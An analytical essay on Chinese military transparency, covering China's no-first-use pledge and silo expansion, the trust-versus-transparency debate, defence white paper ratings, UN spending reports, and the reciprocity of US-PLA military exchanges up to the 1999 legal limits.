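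Zhu did not command missiles or make policy, and that October the head of the Second Artillery repeated the pledge to the visiting American defence secretary. In January 2011 Japan's Kyodo news agency reported that, according to Chinese documents, the PLA would "adjust" the policy if a nuclear power bombed China with far superior conventional weapons. China's foreign ministry called the report groundless, according to Agence France-Presse's *China rejects report of nuclear policy shift* (2011). The Pentagon reported that year that some Chinese officers had written that China should spell out exceptions, but that there was no sign the country's leaders would agree.

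Zhu's remarks show that a senior officer could imagine dropping the pledge in the war that the United States was most worried about, but they do not show that the pledge was false.

### Why China keeps its numbers secret

The obvious way for China to make the pledge more believable is to show that its forces are good only for retaliation. It has been reluctant to do this for the reason Teng gave, that disclosing details of a small arsenal could invite a first strike. Kulacki finds similar reasoning in the Second Artillery textbook, where keeping the United States uncertain is an aim of nuclear operations.

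Even disclosing only the total number of missiles can remove that doubt. Suppose that the United States has found 20 Chinese missiles. If it does not know whether China has 20 or 30, it cannot rule out that ten would survive an attack and be fired back. If China announces that it has 20, the same attack looks much safer, even though China has revealed no locations. The disclosure that would best support the promise would therefore also make China's missiles a weaker deterrent.

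This was a good argument for a very small arsenal. But in 2021, outside analysts studying satellite images found that China was building large fields of missile silos in its north-west. Liang (2026) reports in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* that these fields, together with 30 new silos at older sites, add about 350 launchers to a land-based force that otherwise has around 140. The Pentagon believes that about 100 of the new silos now hold missiles. It puts China's warhead stockpile in the low 600s and thinks China could have 1,000 warheads in service by 2030.

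Kulacki's textbook described a small force, off alert, used only in retaliation. "Small" no longer fits well, and "off alert" is in doubt. In December 2024 China fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession, which the Pentagon took as practice for launching many from silos. The Pentagon thinks China wants to be able to fire once it detects an incoming attack, before the first warhead lands. Doing so would be consistent with no first use if the warning was correct, but a false warning could lead China to strike first by mistake.

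The silos are consistent with China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, since it may want more missiles so that enough would survive an American attack and get past American missile defences. But the pledge stayed the same while the arsenal grew severalfold, so anyone who relied on China's statements of intent would have missed the build-up. Satellites detected the silos while they were still under construction, which supports the American side of the argument.

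Beijing answered in November 2025 with the State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) calls it China's most definitive statement on nuclear weapons in some 20 years. The government writes that "transparency in intentions and policies is of the most practical significance" and that no first use is the most practical measure of all. It says each country should disclose voluntarily, according to its own conditions, and that China keeps its forces at "the minimum level required for national security" and never joins arms races.

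The white paper does not acknowledge the silo fields. It mentions improvements in early warning, rapid response and the ability to survive an attack. It also blames American missile defences and nuclear policy for making the world more dangerous. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* interprets the wording as a refusal to say more about capabilities and locations.

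Some secrecy about the silos makes military sense, because an attacker who did not know which ones were loaded would have to aim at all of them. But this does not explain why China will not say how large an arsenal it plans to have. A planned total is an intention, because leaders could change it by changing their minds, and an enemy could not use a rounded figure to work out which silos to hit. Kiselycznyk and Saunders suggested such a figure in 2010. In 2007, Lawless told Congress that the PLA would not even set a date for talks on nuclear policy, strategy and doctrine. So China is open about the intention it loses least by declaring, and quiet about others.

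The United States, by contrast, publishes a great deal about its nuclear forces but refuses to rule out using them first. Each government asks the other for the kind of openness that the other is most reluctant to offer.

### Trust first or contact first

This reflects a disagreement about whether trust or transparency should come first. Lu put trust first, and so did Chen Zhou of the PLA's Academy of Military Science. When China released its 2010 defence white paper in spring 2011, Chen told the army's newspaper that this order set the PLA apart from Western militaries. He said the two sides should begin by developing common interests and respecting each other's strategic interests. Chen had coordinated the drafting of recent defence white papers, so this was more than a private opinion. The 2010 paper also makes "political mutual trust" the basis for military confidence-building.

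Zhou (2013), in *Understanding China's Military Transparency*, wrote more bluntly that people do not confess to listeners who may be enemies, and that it is up to the West to win China's trust. Luo (2007) was milder, calling transparency the means and mutual confidence the end. He asked only for some "rudimentary" confidence at the start, a position an American official could accept without much trouble.

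David Finkelstein and John Unangst of the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, found the same split in 1999. According to Kan's summary, they described the two approaches to military exchanges as "diametrically opposed". The United States starts with lower-level contacts, hoping they will lead to understanding and then to strategic agreement, while China wants strategic agreement before specific activities. Finkelstein and Unangst wrote that the PLA treats the whole relationship as a political undertaking, and that anyone who measured progress by reciprocity was sure to be disappointed.

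Finkelstein (2010) also observed, in *The Military Dimensions of U.S.–China Security Cooperation*, that senior PLA visitors to the United States care about whom they will see, while American visitors to China have cared about what they will see. He warned that his diagram of the two approaches was an oversimplification.

The 1980s offer some support for the Chinese order of discussing intentions first and forces second. The two governments agreed about the Soviet threat, set Taiwan aside, and only then began exchanges on logistics, maintenance and training. Chinese soldiers learned to use American radars in the United States. Lower-level contacts since 1993 have not produced a comparable strategic agreement. But this may only mean that countries cooperate more easily when they have a common enemy.

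Each side also benefits from the order it recommends. If visits come first, the Americans learn about the PLA before they concede anything. Two former American attachés argued for exchanges partly because the US military learns something from every visit, which is what the PLA suspects. If agreement comes first, China can ask for concessions on Taiwan before it shows anything.

### Whether anyone could meet the condition

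"Trust first" could be a real condition or a polite way of saying no. There is good evidence that some countries have met it. In 1997 China, Russia and three Central Asian states agreed to cut their forces along their common borders and to inspect each other every year. China and Russia also have an agreement to notify each other of missile launches. China had fought the Soviet Union on their shared border in 1969, so the PLA does not permanently refuse transparency to former enemies. Trust may not be the whole explanation, though, because the border agreement also gave China something in return by limiting the forces facing it.

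The condition is much harder for the United States to meet. The 2010 white paper asks for respect for "core interests", which in Chinese usage include Taiwan, and no American government is likely to abandon Taiwan in exchange for more information about the PLA. Chinese officials have not said which smaller steps would be enough. Luo wrote in 2007 that some critics would never be satisfied however much China told them, and in 2011 he argued on China US Focus that each state should decide its own level of openness and that others have no right to intervene. By that reasoning, China could keep refusing to be more open however much trust the two countries built.

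Saunders and Rustici (2011) found in *Chinese Military Transparency* that the white paper Chen was presenting also contained less about Chinese capabilities and modernisation than earlier editions. China may have disclosed less because relations were bad, since it had suspended military contacts in 2010 over arms sales to Taiwan. It could equally have been using talk of openness about intentions to hide a retreat from openness about forces.

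Better evidence would come from watching what the PLA does when trust changes. If the condition is real, China should disclose more to the United States in good years than in bad ones, and more to friendly states than to rivals. It should also be able to say in advance what would satisfy it. If the condition is an excuse, disclosure should stay flat whatever Washington does, or new demands should appear as old ones are met. Kiselycznyk and Saunders noticed that Chinese academics who write about their own country's nuclear forces have to use Western estimates, because their government gives them no figures. Distrust of Americans may explain part of this, since anything Beijing told the academics would reach Washington too, but such thorough secrecy looks at least partly like habit.

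The United States could better test whether "trust first" is a real offer by accepting mutual no first use, which China has requested since 1994. The offer would look real if Beijing then gave even a rough figure for its planned arsenal. If Beijing asked for something else instead, American sceptics would have a much stronger case. Washington has not tried this, for reasons that have more to do with its allies than with Chinese transparency.

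## Whether China has become more open as it has grown stronger

If the PLA keeps secrets because it is weak, it should keep fewer as it grows stronger. It has grown stronger. Adjusted for inflation, Chinese military spending rose from $86 billion in 2006 to $335 billion in 2025, according to *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*, a data page from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. China spent less on defence than Japan in 2000, but by 2025 it spent more than the next 22 countries of the Indo-Pacific combined.

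The weakness explanation would gain support if China regularly published figures it used to withhold, such as numbers of ships or warheads, especially for the branches that had improved most. It would lose support if disclosure stayed flat or shrank. Discoveries by foreigners, such as the silo fields analysts found in satellite images, are not evidence either way. More parades would be only weak evidence for it, because China also held parades when it was weak.

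One difficulty is that the explanation gives no date by which China should become more open. China passed its neighbours in strength long ago but is still behind the United States, so a Chinese officer can always say that it is too early to expect this. Even so, if the explanation is right, China should not become less open as it grows stronger.

On the whole, the PLA now displays far more than it did in the 1990s but publishes only a little more than it did in 2008, and on some subjects it discloses less than it used to.

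### Signs of a shift in 2010

In September 2010 Kardon thought a change had begun. Chinese writers still said that transparency favours the strong, but some now seemed to count China among the strong. That July a *Global Times* editorial about naval exercises in the East China Sea was headlined "Transparent drills add edge to deterrence."

Others in China wanted openness for domestic reasons. A defence ministry spokesman said the main goal of openness was to help the public understand the armed forces. Liu Xiao, whom *Global Times* described as a military scholar, complained that ordinary Chinese people had less access to their own army than foreign officials and journalists did. Kardon thought Liu might be an officer writing under a pseudonym, and that he wanted to build public support for military spending when the budget was growing more slowly.

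The PLA was also showing more of its capabilities. On 1 October 2009 it paraded 52 new weapon systems through Beijing for the 60th anniversary of the People's Republic, and the defence ministry called the parade a step towards transparency. In January 2010 China intercepted a ballistic missile in the middle of its flight and publicised the test, again as an example of openness.

Kardon's main finding, though, was that China had gone further in displaying its weapons than in disclosing what its forces could do with them. A parade proves that a launcher exists and can drive down a street, but is little evidence that its crew could use it in a war. The interception did not show that China had the sensors and command networks it would need to stop a real attack. Li Daguang, of the PLA's National Defense University, told *Global Times* that "parades are not actual war." More realistic tests, announced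 in advance, would have been better evidence, but they might have failed in public. Kardon still expected China to become more transparent over time as its forces grew stronger, although not necessarily in the ways Western governments wanted.

Chinese naval officers were also becoming more frank about their ambitions. In *China's Growing Transparency*, Economy quotes Rear Admiral Zhang Huachen, who said in 2010 that the navy was moving from coastal defence to "far sea defense" and needed bigger ships. She warned that Americans might not like what they heard. This candour came with growing confidence, as the weakness explanation predicts, but it concerned intentions, which China had always said it was willing to discuss.

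### Scoring the white papers

Kiselycznyk and Saunders wanted to measure transparency without relying on impressions. They adapted a template by Choi Kang, a South Korean defence analyst, and divided the contents of a defence white paper into 19 categories, such as command structure and budget trends. Before reading the papers, they wrote criteria for four ratings in each category. A paper scored red if it gave no information on a subject, and generally scored orange if it listed the relevant facts, yellow if it described them and green if it analysed them. Two raters scored each paper separately, then settled their differences by applying the criteria strictly.

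They rated all six Chinese defence white papers from 1998 to 2008 and compared the 2008 edition with 13 others from the Asia-Pacific. China's 2008 paper did much better on policy than on forces:

| Subject | Rating of the 2008 paper | Contents and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Security environment | Medium | World and regional trends, but little on internal problems apart from Taiwan |
| National security goals | Medium | Broad aims, mostly without priorities |
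| Defence policy | Medium to high | Doctrine, including nuclear strategy; less on what each service does |
| Areas of concern | Low to medium | Detailed on Taiwan, silent on the 2008 unrest in Tibet |
| Current forces | Mostly low | No total for personnel and no specific weapon systems |
| Budget and procurement | Among the weakest | A yearly total and three broad categories, but no purchasing plans for specific weapons |
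| International activity | Among the best in the region | Lists of exchanges, exercises and peacekeeping missions |

Kiselycznyk and Saunders found a "gradual but modest" increase in transparency over the decade. For example, the 2006 paper gave more information about command structure than earlier ones. But the 2008 paper was the first to omit the PLA's total size. Other details appeared only once, such as the structure of the air force in 2002. The drafters may have thought of each paper as an update to the last one. Chen Zhou, who coordinated the drafting, discussed details that were new in earlier editions but did not say whether they were still correct.

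China was about as open as India and most Southeast Asian countries. Indonesia and the Philippines were more open, and Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were much more open. Japan was the only country to score green in all four categories on current forces. Its paper listed how many of each major weapon it had and included maps of where units were based.

Strength explains this ranking poorly. Taiwan disclosed more than China, although it is much weaker and faces a real threat of invasion, which by the Chinese argument should make it one of the most secretive governments in Asia. Elections explain the ranking better, since the governments that scored well above China were all democracies. India is an exception, partly because the raters ignored a separate budget report that its defence ministry publishes. Australia lost marks for the same reason, but China probably did not, because it publishes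 no other official documents on its budget or force structure.

The scores measure how much a government says, not whether it is true. A country could earn a green rating with false numbers.

The ratings also give some evidence against the idea that the PLA hid its weakest branches most carefully. The 2008 paper was especially vague about the missile force's weapons, even though conventional missiles were among China's main military advantages. A missile force has good reasons to conceal where its launchers are, but those reasons do not explain why the paper left out the names of missiles that the force had paraded through Beijing.

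### Fewer white papers

China published a defence white paper about every two years up to the 2010 edition, then in 2013, 2015 and July 2019. The 2019 paper was the tenth since 1998 and the first comprehensive one since 2012, according to Li's *People's Daily* article *China releases white paper on national defense in new era*. China has not published another since. In May 2025 it issued a white paper on national security, which CSIS's *What China's 2025 White Paper Says About Its Maritime Strategy* calls the first official policy document on security and defence since 2019, and in November 2025 it issued one on arms control. Neither replaces a regular account of the armed forces.

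The later papers disclosed more in some areas and less in others. The 2013 edition gave personnel numbers for the army, navy and air force but, like the 2015 edition, left out the usual split of spending into personnel, training and equipment. The 2019 paper restored the split for every year from 2010 to 2017 and compared China's budget with those of other countries, which no edition had done since 2008. It largely repeated the 2015 text on nuclear weapons, as the Federation of American Scientists' *New Chinese White Paper Subtly Criticizes Trump’s Approach to Arms Control* points out.

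### Reports to the United Nations

The United Nations asks governments to report their military spending by 30 April each year. In 2008, a year after China joined this system, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said the country's latest report showed the "great importance" Beijing attached to transparency, according to Agence France-Presse's *China sends report to UN on military spending* (2008).

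Beijing says it has reported its military spending to the UN every year, but CSIS found that the UN has Chinese reports for only eight of the 19 fiscal years from 2006 to 2024 (2006 to 2008, 2017, 2020 to 2022, and 2024). Some reports may have been late. The United Nations' *Objective information on military matters, including transparency of military expenditures* (2025), published that July, does not include China among the 62 governments it lists as having reported, so China's figures for 2024 must have arrived later. Those figures, which China did not have to provide, are useful because they show that equipment took 42.4% of the budget, up from about a third in the mid-2000s.

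The United States has a worse record in this system. Wezeman and Wezeman's *International transparency in arms procurement and military expenditure as confidence-building measures* reports that, by the end of 2023, it had filed nothing since its report for 2015. It is also missing from the 2025 list. The missing reports matter less to outsiders because the United States publishes detailed budgets at home, but they make American complaints about China's missing reports look rather selective.

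China also stopped reporting to the UN Register of Conventional Arms, which covers exports and imports of major weapons, after 1996. It stopped because another country had listed its own arms sales to Taiwan, and Beijing objects to anything that treats Taiwan as a state, not because China was weak. China said in 2007 that it would resume reporting because that country had stopped listing the sales, according to an Associated Press report in China Economic Review. It has evidently continued to report, since Wezeman and Wezeman found that Russia was the only one of the ten largest arms exporters that did not report for 2022.

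China's official budget may also have become more accurate. In 2002 the Pentagon thought real spending might be as much as four times the official figure. By 2025 it estimated that real spending was only 32% to 63% above the official figure. This is the best evidence that openness has grown with strength, but the gap may have narrowed partly without any new disclosure. The official budget used to leave out weapons bought abroad, and China now buys far fewer of them. Its arms imports fell by 72% between 2016–20 and 2021–25, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026).

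### Missiles on show, warheads uncounted

In September 2024 the Rocket Force, the successor to the Second Artillery, conducted China's first intercontinental missile test into the Pacific since 1980. China notified the United States beforehand, which the Pentagon called a good thing. Japan said it got no notice from the Chinese military, only a navigational warning about falling space debris.

The advance notice gives some support to the view that China was secretive because it was weak. But the 1980 test makes this evidence less convincing, because China was far weaker then and Xinhua still publicly announced the target area days in advance.

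China showed more at its parade on 3 September 2025, for the 80th anniversary of the end of the Second World War, than it had in 2009. It displayed land-, submarine- and air-launched nuclear missiles together for the first time. Foreign analysts learned of new missile types, but not how many China had.

China has never said how many nuclear warheads it has. SIPRI estimates that it had up to 620 at the start of 2026, compared with 600 a year earlier, and that 34 of them were on missiles or at bases with operational forces. SIPRI finds that nuclear-armed states in general have become more secretive in recent years, partly because arms control agreements that required disclosure have decayed. The United States has published its own total in some years and withheld it in others.

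China's secrecy about its warhead total is still the hardest case to explain by weakness, because China has outgrown the very small arsenal that once justified the secrecy but won't give even a rounded figure.

### Why openness did not follow strength

Chinese officers can reply that China is still weaker than the United States, the one country that worries them. The United States has about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile, six times China's number, and plans to spend nearly $1.09 trillion on defence in fiscal year 2026. This is a reasonable argument for keeping secret anything that American planners could use. But it also means that nobody can test whether strength makes China more open until China reaches parity, and it can't explain why some information disappeared while the gap was closing.

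Mastro's evidence suggests a different version, in which a rising power hides its growth so that rivals do not act early. That would explain why China says nothing about its future purchases, but not why it parades its newest missiles in front of foreign leaders and television cameras.

Bureaucracy probably explains some of the gaps. Kiselycznyk and Saunders think that different organisations draft the chapters of a white paper and that officials then vet the whole text. Several offices could then probably remove a figure, and none has much reason to defend it. The Diplomat's *Why Isn’t China’s Military More Transparent?*, a commentary from 2014, considers whether the PLA was independent enough of the party to resist openness, perhaps to conceal corruption. The independence explanation looks weaker after Xi's purges, since white papers have become rarer under him. Corruption is more plausible,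 since the purges have reached the Rocket Force and two former defence ministers. The purges may also have made it awkward to publish a new account of the armed forces.

The same commentary raises a more worrying possibility, that China's plans depend on surprise, as they did when it entered the Korean War in 1950 and fought India in 1962. A state with such plans would hide its strengths as well as its weaknesses. The author thinks it is more likely that Chinese troops and equipment are less capable than they look.

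This fits Kardon's finding well, since new weapons look impressive on parade but realistic exercises could reveal that crews struggle to use them. In 2014 the PLA opened its monthly press conference to foreign journalists and let the American defence secretary board its aircraft carrier, but The Strategist noted that the PLA still refused to discuss nuclear missiles or cyber operations. If the PLA wants to hide inexperience, bigger budgets will not fix that quickly, and the display and the secrecy could both continue for a long time.

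A wish to hide inexperience does not explain the patchy UN reports or the missing budget categories, because outsiders can learn almost nothing from a breakdown of spending about how well a crew can fight. For information like this, the argument from weakness looks at least partly like a pretext. Chinese officers may believe it and still use it to cover habit or embarrassment. The PLA gave its overall size in white papers up to 2006, left it out in 2008, and published detailed personnel figures in 2013, though it grew stronger throughout.

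## Reciprocity and the record of unequal access

Unlike white papers, visits let each side test the other's openness by comparing what it gives with what it gets. American critics have complained since the 1990s that the PLA takes much more than it gives. Whether they are right depends on what the two sides are supposed to exchange.

Reciprocity can mean equal numbers, with as many Chinese visits to American bases as American visits to Chinese ones. It can mean like for like, so that if Americans spend a day with a Chinese tank division, the PLA gets a day with an American one. It can also mean equal value, with each side learning about as much as the other, though perhaps about quite different subjects.

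An exchange can be fair by one measure and unfair by another, as in an example Kan gives from military colleges. American schools tended to put foreign officers into classes with Americans. The PLA taught foreigners in separate classes and buildings until March 2009, when its Air Force Command College reportedly began to mix them with Chinese students. In a one-for-one swap of students, the numbers and the kind of school would have matched, but Americans in China would have met far fewer of their hosts.

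### Counting the visits

*U.S.-China Security Management* (Pollpeter 2004), a study for the US Air Force by the research organisation RAND, used Pentagon records to count visits in the 1990s. It lists 51 Chinese units and institutions that American delegations visited from 1993 to 1999, and 71 American ones that the PLA visited from 1994 to 1999.

The periods differ by a year, and the American list repeats some places, such as the naval base at Norfolk. If both counts start in 1994 and include each place once, the totals are 50 and about 65. The PLA made 137 visits to the places on the American list. The list of Chinese places gives only the years in which Americans visited, which add up to at least 81 visits.

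The PLA visited more places, and more often, but the kinds of place were fairly similar. Colleges and academies make up a third of the Chinese list and about a quarter of the American one, and both lists include headquarters, naval bases, air bases and combat divisions. The Americans were more generous in a few cases. They let a Chinese delegation into Sandia National Laboratory, which works on nuclear weapons, while one of the 51 Chinese entries is a military museum. Chinese officers also toured nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers, which aren't counted because the American list omits individual ships. Those tours included a landing on a carrier's deck and a catapult take-off.

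### Showcase units

In reports to Congress in 2002 and 2003, the Pentagon claimed that since the 1980s the PLA had shown American delegations only "showcase" units and never advanced ones. RAND found that this "appears to be inaccurate". American visitors had been to one of the PLA's two active marine brigades and to the 9th Air Division, which flew the F-8II, then the only Chinese aircraft that could refuel in the air. In 1998 they watched four attack aircraft of the 28th Air Division fire live weapons. RAND also counts visits to some poorly equipped infantry divisions as evidence against the Pentagon's claim, but this evidence is weaker, because a unit with old equipment can still be a showcase if its soldiers are well drilled.

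Americans hardly ever saw the PLA training for its own purposes. RAND knew of only one Chinese exercise that Americans had attended, in November 2000, and people disagreed about whether the PLA had staged it. Chinese officers, by contrast, had watched unscripted training at the US Army's National Training Center in California, at the air force's Red Flag air combat exercise and with the Marines.

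Critics often cite two visits. In May 1997 the PLA invited General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to see what its 15th Airborne Army could do. Larry Wortzel, who had served twice as an army attaché in Beijing, later told Congress that the general saw a highly scripted routine. In January 1998 Defense Secretary William Cohen visited an air defence command centre in Beijing. According to Kan, Wortzel called it "a hollow shell of a local headquarters" and said it was not equivalent to the national command centre that Americans had shown to Chinese leaders.

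Cohen's visit counts as one more Chinese site that Americans saw. It was an exchange of one command centre visit for another, and Kan lists the site among those that the PLA opened to foreigners for the first time. Yet if Wortzel was right, Cohen learned almost nothing there. Wortzel assumed that the PLA was hiding something better. It may have been, since it had refused to let Cohen see its national command centre, but seeing an empty room is no evidence of whether the real one was impressive.

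American hosts also put on displays for their visitors. Three months after Shalikashvili's trip, General Fu Quanyou, chief of the PLA's General Staff, watched a live-fire demonstration at Fort Bragg, home of the 82nd Airborne Division. RAND describes the displays there as staged. Wortzel and Schriver (2000) set out the case against the exchanges in a panel discussion, *Proper Scope, Purpose, and Utility of U.S. Relations China's Military*. Wortzel recalled another Chinese visit in 1997, when the guests saw only demonstrations that were open to the public. He thought this was fair, because he had been to the PLA's 6th Tank Division so often that he had his own drinking cup there, and his hosts had never shown him anything.

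Conversations during visits were also unequal. According to RAND, PLA briefers gave approximate numbers of troops and weapons where Americans gave exact ones, and somebody from the PLA's foreign affairs office listened in. In 1997, members of a Chinese delegation to the United States would not say which unit they belonged to, what aircraft they flew or even what province they came from. China's secrecy laws are so strict that an officer is safer saying nothing. One experienced American told RAND that it helped to send questions well in advance, so that senior officers could decide what their subordinates were allowed to discuss.

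The Americans also wasted opportunities. Their delegations kept returning to the same bases, partly because these were near the Great Wall or the terracotta warriors. Some of the officers were about to retire, and many got no briefing on what to ask and wrote no report afterwards. When a deputy chief of the PLA's General Staff visited in July 1997, the PLA wanted to learn about American joint organisation and training. Pacific Command wanted to impress him, explain its mission and build a personal relationship, but it did not set out to learn about the PLA. The Americans were therefore partly responsible for what they failed to learn on that visit.

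### What each side refused

In 1998 the chief of staff of the US Air Force asked to fly in a Su-27, a Russian-designed fighter that was then among the PLA's most advanced aircraft. He also asked to see how Chinese units were using it and to learn about the F-10, a fighter China was developing. Kan reports that the PLA turned down all three requests.

That December the PLA asked to watch an exercise at the National Training Center, with direct access to two American divisions. Chinese officers had visited the center in 1994 and 1997, but this time they wanted more access than other countries got. The US Army objected that the PLA would learn things useful in war and was unlikely to offer anything similar. Army officials reportedly felt pressure from Cohen and the head of Pacific Command to agree, but in March 1999 the Pentagon refused. It also refused to let the PLA observe Red Flag that year.

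The army's first objection sounds much like the Chinese case for secrecy, although it came from the stronger side. The Pentagon's reluctance to host the visitors suggests that strong countries don't always gain by showing their strength. Watching tanks fire shows visitors that the United States is strong, but if they spend days with a division in training, they may learn how to strengthen their own army. American officials were happy for the PLA to see American strength but grew wary of helping it build its own. Congress wrote a similar distinction into law later in 1999.

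In later years the PLA remained more reluctant than the US military to show its exercises. In August 2003 it let 27 observers from the United States and other countries watch one at its largest training base, in Inner Mongolia. None of the seven foreign observers at a landing exercise the next year were American, though it is unclear whether the PLA had invited any Americans. No Americans observed the big Chinese exercises with Russia in 2005 and 2007 either. In June 2006, US Pacific Command invited Chinese observers to an exercise with three aircraft carriers off Guam.

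### What China opened

Some of the refusals were temporary. Kan lists examples from 1995 to 2014 in which the PLA gave American officials access that it said no foreigner had had before:

| Kind of access | Place or weapon, with year |
|---|---|
| Headquarters and control centres | Satellite control centre in Xi'an (1995); Guangzhou Military Region (1997); air defence centre in Beijing (1998); Beijing Aerospace Control Center (2004); missile force headquarters (2005) |
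| Army units, schools and training grounds | 47th Group Army (1998); Armored Force Engineering Academy (2000); Inner Mongolia training base (2003); 39th Group Army (2006); 121st Infantry Division (2012) |
| Naval and air bases | Zhanjiang, home port of the South Sea Fleet (2003); Jining Air Force Base (2007) |
| Weapons | FB-7 fighter (2006); Su-27 fighter and T-99 tank (2007); Song-class submarine and Luzhou-class destroyer (2007); CSS-7 short-range missile and Yuan-class submarine (2011); aircraft carrier *Liaoning* (2014) |

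Some of these firsts are doubtful. According to RAND, Americans had already been to the Xi'an centre in 1993, to an armoured forces college in Beijing in 1996 and to the naval base at Zhanjiang in 1997. The PLA may have opened new parts of these places later, or the later visits may have been less novel than they sounded.

Weapons appear on the list only from 2006, and the PLA let Americans see the Su-27 nine years after refusing them a flight in one. This is better evidence than the white papers that the PLA becomes more open as it gains strength. But looking over an aircraft on the ground is more like watching a parade than an exercise, and letting Americans watch a squadron train would have revealed more.

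Kan's list ends with the *Liaoning* in 2014. The later attaché tours of a peacekeeping centre and a party museum were much less sensitive, although a host is unlikely to reveal anything on a tour for dozens of countries at once. In 2015, Kamphausen still judged in *Enhancing U.S.-China Military-to-Military Exchanges* that the military relationship was "important but far from effective".

### Who gained more

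Randall Schriver, who had handled China policy at the Pentagon, said on the panel with Wortzel that the United States had "failed miserably" to get a view of the PLA's modernisation. He thought pressing for reciprocity had also failed, because secrecy is central to Chinese deterrence, and that American displays of strength had mostly helped the PLA plan for a war over Taiwan.

Wortzel (1999) reports in *Why Caution Is Needed in Military Contacts with China* that in 1988 an American general gave the PLA a computer simulation for training commanders, over the objections of American diplomats. About nine years later, Wortzel found a Chinese army college using a modified version to practise attacks across the Taiwan Strait. He had also seen American officers explain to Chinese air force visitors how to coordinate civilian air traffic with low-level bombing and in-flight refuelling.

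Wortzel told the panel that on another visit a Chinese general produced a list of 19 American field manuals he wanted, on subjects such as electronic warfare. His host promised to send them. Wortzel asked how the Chinese had drawn up the list and learned that these were the only manuals they had not been able to get online. He stopped the gift and offered to exchange the manuals one for one for similar ones from the PLA.

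The simulation is good evidence that the PLA gained something, but it dates from the 1980s, when the United States was selling China weapons and wanted it to be stronger against the Soviet Union. It is weak evidence about the visits of the 1990s. The manuals suggest that the PLA could learn a great deal about American forces without visits. RAND thinks that much of the PLA's knowledge may have come from translating published American writings, although it concludes that the visits helped to some extent. RUSI's *China's Foreign Military Relations* quotes China's 2004 defence white paper, which says openly that the PLA "draws on the valuable experience of foreign armed forces".

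For an army trying to reform itself, some lessons that involved no secrets may have been more useful than a tour of a submarine. In late 1998 Major General Dong Wancai's delegation spent nearly two weeks studying how the United States recruits and trains officers. It visited West Point, the Air Force Academy, and officer training programmes at Princeton and other universities.

The former attachés Kenneth Allen and Eric McVadon argued in 1999 that the US military learns something from every visit. They did not claim that the exchange was equal, and they wanted a long-term programme that would not help the PLA fight better. This is close to Wortzel's rule that contacts should do nothing to improve the PLA's ability to wage war on Taiwan or on America's friends. The two sides mainly disagreed about how much an American can learn from a scripted visit. An American can probably learn a little.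 One group from the US Naval War College, for example, learned on its visit that Chinese officers held several views of how technology was changing war.

RAND reports a better argument for the defenders, that Americans started out knowing much less about the PLA than the PLA knew about the American military. A Chinese officer who has read the American manuals gains little from hearing them summarised at Fort Bragg, while a small fact about the PLA may be new to everyone in the Pentagon. If so, equal access would favour the United States, and the Americans could learn more even when the PLA saw more.

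The public evidence doesn't show which side gained more. RAND had no accounts from Chinese participants and could not assess the intelligence from American visits in an unclassified study. It concluded that the United States gave more access, and more valuable access, than it got, but that both militaries learned something. In *Going Nowhere Slowly*, Hooper (2006) concluded that American military engagement with China from 1994 to 2001 failed to meet its stated objectives and had little or no influence on Chinese policies that conflicted with American interests. That judgment is harsher, but it addresses a different question, since Americans could have learned a lot about the PLA without changing Chinese policies.

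### What a visit costs the host

So far, a visit's value has been measured by what the guest learns. The PLA has more reason to consider what the host loses, since a visit worth little to the Americans could do China a great deal of harm.

In the earlier example, the attacker does not attack its neighbour if it thinks the chance that the neighbour is strong is above 25%. Suppose a visit to one badly trained brigade lowers its estimate from 30% to 20%. The attacker has learned little, and an attack is now worth only 2 to it on average, but the neighbour has lost the doubt that was keeping it safe. Letting the neighbour's officers tour the attacker's bases in return would not make up for that.

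The reasons the PLA gives for refusing visits partly fit this. RAND reports that it calls some units too backward to show without embarrassment, and sometimes says it cannot afford to host guests. But embarrassment is not the same as danger. Finkelstein and Unangst, whom RAND quotes, also found that the PLA controlled what Americans saw partly to support its claim that it was too backward to threaten anyone, an aim that gave it no reason to hide its worst brigades.

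Only the host knows how much a visit would harm it, so a guest can't easily tell a real objection from an excuse. Chinese officers face the same problem with American refusals. They complain that the Pentagon also keeps them out of facilities and declines to discuss some subjects, and they can't verify its reasons.

### Whether to stop asking for reciprocity

RAND considered a bargain in which each military would give the other genuine access and could cancel or postpone the exchanges if it got only a show in return. The two visits could be of different types. Americans might go to a Su-27 base, for instance, while Chinese officers heard briefings on logistics. RAND calls this "value-based reciprocity". This approach would make it harder for a host to offer a place of no importance, but the two sides would have to agree on what a logistics briefing was worth.

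The PLA might have accepted such a deal, because it wanted help with its reforms. But it most wanted knowledge that would help it fight, and American law restricted sharing it. So the United States would have been asking for real access while offering little that the PLA valued.

RAND therefore advised Washington to stop treating reciprocity as an issue. It recommended high-level talks, exchanges between military colleges and better preparation, and Pollpeter thought visits to facilities were less likely to be effective. This advice is sensible if the aim is to avoid an accidental war, since the two governments can explain their policies on Taiwan without comparing tank divisions. The advice is riskier when an exchange involves military know-how. An American general was ready to give away 19 field manuals, and he kept them because Wortzel asked what the PLA would give in return.

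## US legal limits on what Chinese officers may see

Section 1201 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2000, enacted in October 1999, restricts what the US armed forces may show the PLA. American officers can sometimes cite it when they turn down a Chinese request, and Chinese officials treat it as proof that Washington keeps secrets too. Washington does keep secrets, but the section leaves nearly every decision to the Secretary of Defense, and the Pentagon was already refusing Chinese requests before it became law.

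### The worries of 1999

Early in 1999 the *Washington Times* revealed that the Pentagon had a "Gameplan" for that year's exchanges with the PLA. Representative Dana Rohrabacher wrote to Defense Secretary Cohen in March to object. According to Kan, he worried that events for Chinese officers who worked on logistics, procurement, supply and chemical warfare might help the PLA modernise, and that American allies and eventually American soldiers would suffer for it. Congress included both logistics and chemical defence in the list it wrote into law that autumn.

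Congress was also alarmed about Chinese espionage. On 9 June, after an inquiry into it led by Representatives Christopher Cox and Norman Dicks, the House voted 428 to 0 to tighten security at the nuclear weapons laboratories (Congressional Record, 1999). Members then agreed to lie detector tests for people with access to weapon designs, fines for careless contractors and yearly audits of technology transfers to China. Tim Roemer, a member of the House intelligence committee, said the Chinese had probably been spying on the United States for 30 years.

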